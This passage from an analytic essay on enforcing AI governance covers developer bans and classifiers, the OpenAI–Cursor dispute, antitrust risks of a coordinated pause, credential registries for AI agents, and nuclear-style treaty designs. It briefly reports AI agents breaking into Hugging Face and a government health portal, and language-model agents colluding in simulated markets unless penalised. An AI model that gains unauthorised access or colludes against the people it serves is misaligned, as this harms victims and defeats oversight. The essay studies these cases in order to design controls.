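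A compulsory fee would also make the regulator harder to threaten. If five developers funded a voluntary body equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a fifth by leaving. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single departure would hurt it much. But even a compulsory fee gives little protection if companies can choose which regulator they pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Comptroller's supervision for another federal agency, which also depended on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

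## Companies that police users, rivals and AI agents

An AI developer can police its customers by contract, without a law or an outside evaluator. Anyone who opens an account accepts a usage policy, and the developer can then watch for breaches, decide that one has occurred, close the account and hear the appeal. Developers have also used this power against competitors. Some researchers want a comparable system for AI agents, in which an agent that misbehaves could lose access to thousands of services at once.

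### Bans, appeals and reports to the police

Usage policies typically forbid fraud, malware, weapons work and child abuse material. Developers use classifiers to search for breaches. These are usually smaller AI models that score conversations for signs of forbidden use. A high score can block an answer immediately or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who may warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

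When serious breaches are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve a serious crime. A classifier that catches 95% of the crimes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would raise 950 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If the developer closed every flagged account, more than 99% of its bans would be mistakes, so it needs further checks before it punishes anyone.

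Developers' own reports show what this monitoring can achieve. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. The police probably could not have gathered the same evidence in time. But developers choose which cases to publish, and their reports don't show how many attackers they missed.

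On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also reports that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. So fewer than 4% of the bans led to an appeal, and about 3% of the appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many bans were mistakes, because many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers who never meant to appeal, while some innocent users may have given up. An outside reviewer could estimate the number by checking a random sample of bans. If, for example, 2% were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 29,000 accounts in those six months, about 17 times as many as it restored.

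A banned user normally appeals by filling in a form, and staff at the same company decide the case. Going to court is seldom worthwhile. OpenAI's standard consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability to a user at the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can switch to another, but a small business that has built its product on one model may lose weeks of income before anyone reads its appeal.

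Companies also report some breaches to the authorities. American law requires online companies to report child abuse material they know about, and OpenAI sent 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to Wired. For threats of violence, OpenAI, rather than a public body, sets the threshold. It said in August 2025 that it may tell the police if reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, it had banned an account over violent conversations but decided not to report them, the Wall Street Journal later found. The account belonged to the person behind the school shooting over which British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. A lower threshold might have produced a warning, but it would also send police to the homes of novelists and people who were only venting.

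### Identity checks and reserved capabilities

Banning people does little if they can return under another name. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to show a government identity document before they can use certain advanced models, and each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified security workers more help with tasks that its models might otherwise refuse. In July, commercial models would not help Hugging Face's staff investigate the attack, a problem that such a programme might have prevented.

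In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, to about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later announced about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

The safety case for restricting access is good, since a model that finds flaws helps whoever gets it first. But the developer also decides which companies get a head start. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all launch partners, and all had invested in Anthropic. Any sensible list would probably have included them anyway, because much of the world relies on their software and hardware. It is harder to judge the case of a hospital or regional bank that applied and heard nothing. If a developer published its criteria and the number of applicants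 it turned down for each reason, outsiders could at least see whether similar applicants got similar answers.

### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI, and its users can choose among models from several developers. SpaceX bought it on 14 August 2026. SpaceX, run by Elon Musk, also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra.

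OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains the decision as a matter of trust. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by distilling OpenAI's models. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, so OpenAI would have lost that option if it had waited for SpaceX to misbehave.

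Distillation makes it hard to separate safety from commercial interests, because a model trained on another's answers may lack the original's safeguards and also competes with it. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's withdrawal of its models from Cursor strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

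Truell also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so losing them would hardly have destroyed the business. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor the same day. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Allowing this seems odd if Cursor itself was the danger, though it would have let OpenAI monitor each customer's account separately instead of relying on SpaceX.

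OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, described in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* finds the protections vague and repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

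The text of the new protections would be the most useful evidence about OpenAI's motive. If they let OpenAI detect bulk copying and check what SpaceX trains its models on, the risk fell between August and December. If they mostly repeat the old terms, the August notice looks more like a negotiating tactic. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has cut off non-competitors with a similar record, and whether its safety staff or its sales staff first proposed the cut-off.

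Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, AI Central reports, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, a rule that plainly protects its business.

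A customer in Cursor's position has few legal protections. American companies can usually choose their customers, although a monopolist has less freedom to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those the provider drops.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

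OpenAI could cite past breaches, but Anthropic restricts Chinese-owned customers because of who owns them, regardless of their conduct. Claude was already unavailable in China, but Chinese companies could reach it through foreign subsidiaries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic closed that route by barring organisations controlled by companies in places where it does not sell, including any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

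Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 80% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives 48%, just under the limit, but the Shanghai company still controls the firm. The announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership, so whether the rule covered the firm would depend on how Anthropic interpreted the word "control".

Anthropic gives both security and commercial reasons for restricting Chinese-owned firms. It says Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could use Claude for military work. It also says Chinese companies could distil Claude and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and its allies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had already called publicly for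 technological sanctions on China. That is consistent with a sincere fear of Chinese power, but also with the interests of a company that has Chinese rivals.

The revenue Anthropic expected to lose is better evidence. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a lot for its size at the time. A business might accept such a loss to hold back future competitors, but that would be an expensive and uncertain investment. The rule may not hold them back. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of American products has spurred China's own models to grow.

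Anthropic sells in some authoritarian states, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose governments can also put pressure on local companies. Anthropic could reply that these states pose a smaller military threat to the United States. That may be true, but then the rule follows American foreign policy more closely than any general principle about authoritarian control. A private company is entitled to choose its customers on that basis. But the rule sanctions a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent and a harmless product even if the firm has committed no breach, and the firm could win an appeal only by changing its owner. Only very powerful customers can retaliate, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use.

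### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

Developers can also try to police one another. Many people in the industry would like to slow down but fear falling behind rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. An agreement would help only if each company expected the others to keep it. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how price-fixing agreements last.

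Suppose a company earns C each quarter while everyone keeps the agreement, D while it cheats undetected, and N once the others have found out and retaliated, with D > C > N. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives next quarter. If the others discover cheating after one quarter, keeping the agreement pays when:

d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C = 10, D = 16 and N = 6, d must be at least 0.6. If the others take two quarters to discover the cheating, the cheat earns 16 twice, and d must be at least 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Fast verification and heavy punishment therefore make agreements to overcharge customers more stable, as well as agreements to prevent a catastrophe.

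Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise not to develop or release products. A plaintiff would also use the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work to prove that an agreement existed.

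*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a pause, all triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities. Their legal risks vary a great deal.

| Version | Who makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | The developers, by mutual promise | High, possibly illegal per se |
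| Shared auditor | An auditor that each developer hires separately | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Legal duty | The law | Largely disappears |

Safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

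On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as proof of intent.

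The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually, only to an agreement that makes paid subscriptions worth less, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Public enthusiasm for a slower pace is weak evidence of a binding deal, since nobody seems to have agreed on a speed, a test or a penalty. But the potential damages are large because winning plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If a slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $30, the companies would owe $900 million.

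Anthropic's latest delay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone else. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company would start training its next flagship model at least six weeks late. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If the companies enforced such limits by private agreement, they would again fall in Felstead's second row. But American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition.

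*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records Anthropic's request for official guidance on which forms of safety cooperation antitrust law allows. A March 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. It also proposes legal safe harbours for cooperation that meets set conditions. A 1984 law on joint research is a partial model. It guarantees that courts will judge participants by the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. Guidance alone would be weaker because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

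A good exemption would be narrow. It could cover test results, security failures and the conditions for a pause, but not prices, customers or launch dates for ordinary products. An outside body should decide when a pause begins and ends, because the companies would otherwise be tempted to prolong one that suited them. The exemption could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Even then, a pause among four American companies would leave foreign developers free to continue and give those four a say over how quickly any signatory could catch up with them.

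### Identities and reputations for AI agents

When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company could not tell whose they were. Websites have the same difficulty with ordinary agents, which often look like any other visitor. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system an identifier, linked to information such as who developed it and how it has behaved. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certify what it can do, report incidents and undo its actions.

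*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) expects AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. It recommends building these markets deliberately, with controls on how far trouble inside them can spread to the human economy. Credentials and reputations would help agents decide whom to deal with. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Tomašev and colleagues published later that year, argues that very general abilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model, so testing each agent separately could miss the danger. It suggests auditing the whole market and adding circuit breakers, which would halt trading as stock exchanges do in a crash.

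A reputation score deters cheating only if a cheater cannot start again under a new name. If cheating earns $500 and a new identity costs $5, a bad score is a trivial penalty. A registry could instead require a $1,000 deposit and keep it after a proven fraud. Cheating would then lose money on average if the registry caught cheaters more than half the time. But the deposit would also keep out honest people who cannot afford it.

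There is some evidence that sanctions can change agents' conduct. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had language models run competing companies in a simulated market. Without an enforcer, the agents colluded severely in 50% of runs. This fell to 5.6% when a program automatically applied published rules and penalties, whereas telling the agents not to collude brought no reliable improvement. The result is more encouraging than Teo's public goods games, in which punishment had no effect. But the program could monitor everything that happened in the market, which no registry could do on the open internet.

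### Revoking an agent's credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) would extend the standards behind ordinary website log-ins, so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and for what. Suppose a travel company in Porto runs a booking agent with such a credential, and a fault makes it reserve hotel rooms that nobody wants, one every 20 seconds. A revocation might go like this:

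1. Before the agent starts work, a registry checks the company's identity and signs a credential. The credential names the company, limits the agent to bookings under €500 and gives it a numbered place on a public status list.
2. The agent shows the credential to each hotel's website and uses a secret key to prove that the credential is its own. The website checks the registry's signature and the status list.
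3. A hotel notices 60 reservations without guests and sends the records to the registry.
4. The registry suspends the credential, tells the company why and asks for its side of the story.
5. If the company has no good answer, the registry marks the credential as revoked. It also revokes any credentials that the agent has passed on to helper agents.
6. Hotels turn the agent away once they download the new list. If they do this hourly, the agent could make up to 180 more reservations after the suspension. If they do it every 10 minutes, it could make 30.
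7. The company repairs the agent and applies for a new credential, or appeals.

After its credential is revoked, an agent can keep running unless the company, the model's developer or the owner of the computers switches it off, and it can still use any website that doesn't require one. An agent that breaks in, as the July agents did, has no reason to show a credential. Registries are therefore better suited to policing faulty or dishonest traders than hackers.

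### Who runs the registry and what it sees

If websites asked the registry about an agent at every visit, the registry would learn where the agent went. An agent that made 200 visits a day would leave 73,000 records a year, perhaps including visits to its owner's clinic, bank and trade union. A 2025 World Wide Web Consortium standard avoids much of this tracking. Websites download a list covering at least 131,072 credentials, so the registry cannot tell which one they want to check. The list is only about 16 kilobytes before compression. But the registry would still know who owns each agent, and it would learn a good deal from complaints about what some of them do.

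A model developer would be a capable registrar because it can inspect an agent's logs and often stop the model. But it would also police agents that run on its rivals' models, and could do across much of the web what OpenAI threatened to do to a single coding tool. Large online shops have a similar conflict of interest. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the customer's rights, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements. To stop fraud, a shop needs to know which visitors are agents, but it can use the same knowledge to favour its own agents.

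A public registry would have less commercial bias, but officials could learn which agents belong to journalists or political opponents and cut them off. Competing private registries would spread power more widely, though operators might then choose the most lenient one. Another option is to have private companies issue credentials, an independent body decide on revocations, and a court or tribunal hear appeals. The travel company in Porto could then appeal to someone other than the registry that suspended its agent, but it might wait weeks for an answer while its competitors took its bookings.

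## Enforcement between states

A company whose AI agent loses its credential can appeal to a court if a fair system exists. When a state is accused of breaking an AI agreement, the International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if the states involved have agreed to its jurisdiction. No world police force exists to enforce the court's judgment, so other states have to impose any penalty, and they usually have their own interests in the result.

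Inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in. The states that decide whether the country broke a rule may be its rivals, and it may be strong enough to retaliate against sanctions. Governments faced the same difficulties in 1946, when they tried to bring the atomic bomb under common control.

### The Baruch Plan

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch proposed on behalf of the United States an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch expected this to make inspection simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to prove what it was for. The same rule would be hard to apply to AI, because lawful businesses run data centres all over the world.

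Baruch took most of the structure from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had submitted to President Truman in March. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he went much further by adding automatic punishment. He listed five kinds of violation, from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work, and wanted the treaty to fix the penalties. Under his plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. His reason was lack of time, since he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

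Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. It called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks, as quoted in a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

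The two plans would have put different countries at risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and its uranium to outsiders while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building their own. Baruch proposed moving in stages but left open who would decide when the controls worked well enough for the United States to disarm.

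The commission endorsed a version of Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan, which would have limited the Soviet Union's veto, then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Even with better staging, the plan might have failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

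### The nuclear bargain

Governments later settled for much weaker enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

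IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone. They report to the agency's 35-state board, which can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council. Only the Council can order binding sanctions or authorise force, and its five permanent members are the same five states that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

North Korea built nuclear weapons despite this system. In 1993 it refused a special inspection that the agency had demanded after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, and in 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, but the country kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

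Israel and the United States attacked Iran on their own judgment of the danger, without waiting for the Council. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

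The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. It has also preserved the original inequality between the five nuclear powers it recognises and its other members. The members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and all five powers still have their weapons. India, which never joined, has long called the treaty discriminatory.

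### Four designs for AI

Proposals for AI divide the same jobs in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI, which it expects to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Others want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. A US-led standards body, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposes, could decide which foreign models reach American customers.

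| Proposal | Who observes | Who decides a breach | Who strikes | Who is exempt in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, national spies | The US and China jointly, or a state that decides to strike | Any member | The US and China, from joint findings that either one blocks |
| IAEA-style agency | International inspectors | A board of member states | The Security Council, or states acting alone | Permanent members and the allies they protect |
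| Mutual sabotage | Each rival's spies | Each rival for itself | Each rival | States too strong to attack |
| US-led standards body | The body's testers and federal agencies | The body, under federal oversight | American authorities, by barring a release | Models that nobody releases in the US |

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and some existing models exceed it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller runs would not.

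To enforce these limits, the members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take four years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could still complete a run that needed approval.

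Chip controls would also weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 and would not need approval. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods and faster chips. To check that researchers comply, inspectors could interview them and monitor where they work.

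An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, though others might join later. The council could act only by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft thus restores the veto that Baruch tried to remove.

The Council would also have to approve short-notice visits to suspected sites. Scher and colleagues model these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it, so the accused state cannot block one alone. Even so, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a better voting rule might not be enough.

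The draft relies on force to make up for these vetoes. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it could condemn an American attack only if the United States agreed.

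Another clause would lower the standard of proof by requiring members to assume that any unauthorised run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. A country that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a weather model without permission would fall under that assumption, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The country could ask for an exemption in advance, but either Council member could veto the request.

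A state could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still face attack afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent an exit like North Korea's, but they also make it hard for a state with a sincere complaint to leave.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign. Their plan also depends on AI systems being unable to do much dangerous research themselves. Otherwise, inspectors would have to check not only how people train new models but also how they use existing ones, which is much harder to check. A person can also fear superintelligence without supporting a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues far more fully that the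 danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy or that states need one now.

### An agency on the IAEA model

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an AI body similar to the IAEA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such ideas into a treaty, and it drew on the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

An international staff would probably look more impartial to a country like Brazil than inspectors sent by the United States and China. But its job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium and take samples that reveal how a plant has enriched it. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and anyone with access to the finished model can copy it to another country.

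Inspectors would therefore need access to computing records, and perhaps to training code, which are valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually examine a site and report only whether it complies. But states would then have to trust that system, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with it.

An IAEA-style agency would also have to refer serious cases to another body. If that body were the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The agency could still expose a violation, which may be useful even when nobody can punish it.

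### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, doubted that states would keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China could see the project by satellite and would have strong reasons to attack it before it succeeded.

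They think rivals can already deter one another, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or model weights, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

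A state could expect to lose its project if any one rival found the risk unacceptable, so the most nervous rival would in effect set the limit for everyone. If five rivals judged independently and each had a 5% chance of wrongly finding the risk unacceptable, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

Such a state might not need much evidence. It would expect to gain from an attack when:

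p × L > K

Here p is the probability that the project is dangerous and the attack would stop it, L is the loss the attack would prevent, and K is the loss the attacker would incur, including from retaliation. If L is 100 times K, the expected loss prevented exceeds K once p is above 1%. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist, and the purpose of a training run may be even harder to judge from outside.

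To prevent mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections of projects that might look threatening. These precautions are sensible, but they require rivals to negotiate many of the questions a treaty would have to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope fear of sabotage will push states towards verification.

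Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

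Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a fortified data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want states to agree not to fortify their centres, citing the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. But the United States left that treaty in 2002.

Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attack. But a state that blames a software fault will probably restart the run. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

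### A US-led standards body and foreign models

Once Hassabis's body made its tests compulsory, a French or Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to submit its models too. No American inspector would need to enter France or China, and the worst penalty would be losing the American market. Restricting market access is therefore much less dangerous than sabotage, but a developer that did not need American customers could ignore the tests.

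Open-weight models would be the hardest to control. If the body rejected a Chinese model whose weights were already online, Americans could still download it. Federal officials would have to act against the American websites that hosted the model or the companies that used it. A Chinese developer might also refuse to hand an unreleased model to a body that works with American national laboratories, and an American developer would probably refuse a similar request from Beijing.

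The EU and China already set conditions for foreign models in their own markets. A state's power to enforce such conditions depends on the size of its market. If Uruguay accounted for 0.1% of the sales of a developer that earned €20 billion a year, a ban there would cost the developer €20 million a year. Changing the model might cost more than that, in which case Uruguay would have to accept whatever version the larger markets had approved.

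### States without compute

Most countries are in Uruguay's position or a weaker one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI systems, China about 15%, and the rest of the world the remaining 10%.

If a university in Lagos wanted to use 10^23 operations to train a model in Yoruba and Hausa, MIRI's draft treaty would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing. A university in Boston would need the same approvals, so this rule formally treats Nigeria and the United States alike. But as with nuclear weapons, the countries that developed the technology first would keep their lead, because American companies could continue to sell the larger models they had trained before the treaty, while Nigerian companies could never train models of that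 size.

Nigeria could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt amendments of its own without Nigeria's consent. If Nigeria stayed outside the agreement, it would lose access to AI chips and could still face attack. Its signature would therefore be poor evidence that it consented freely, for the same reason that Simmons would not treat a developer's continued work as consent to the Panel.

Supporters of enforcement can reply that Nigeria has not consented to the present situation either. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. People in countries without data centres would face that risk too. Smaller harms have already crossed borders. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

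This is a good argument against leaving AI companies alone, and it gives states without compute a reason to want some enforcement. But it does not show that the two countries that create most of the danger should control the enforcer. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it could act quickly and because no agreement would work without both powers. They may be right that the United States and China would refuse to be outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. That would explain why other states might have to accept the arrangement, but it would not give the two powers a right to rule them.

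A few states have more influence than their computing power alone would give them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. According to the draft's commentary, states with such leverage might join the Council. Taiwan is a difficult case because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and MIRI suggests letting it accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Nigeria has no comparable leverage, so a seat for it would depend on the other members' goodwill.

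States without compute can still vote on AI governance at the United Nations, where every member has one vote in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and neither body covers military AI or can inspect a data centre. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

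### Chip export controls as enforcement

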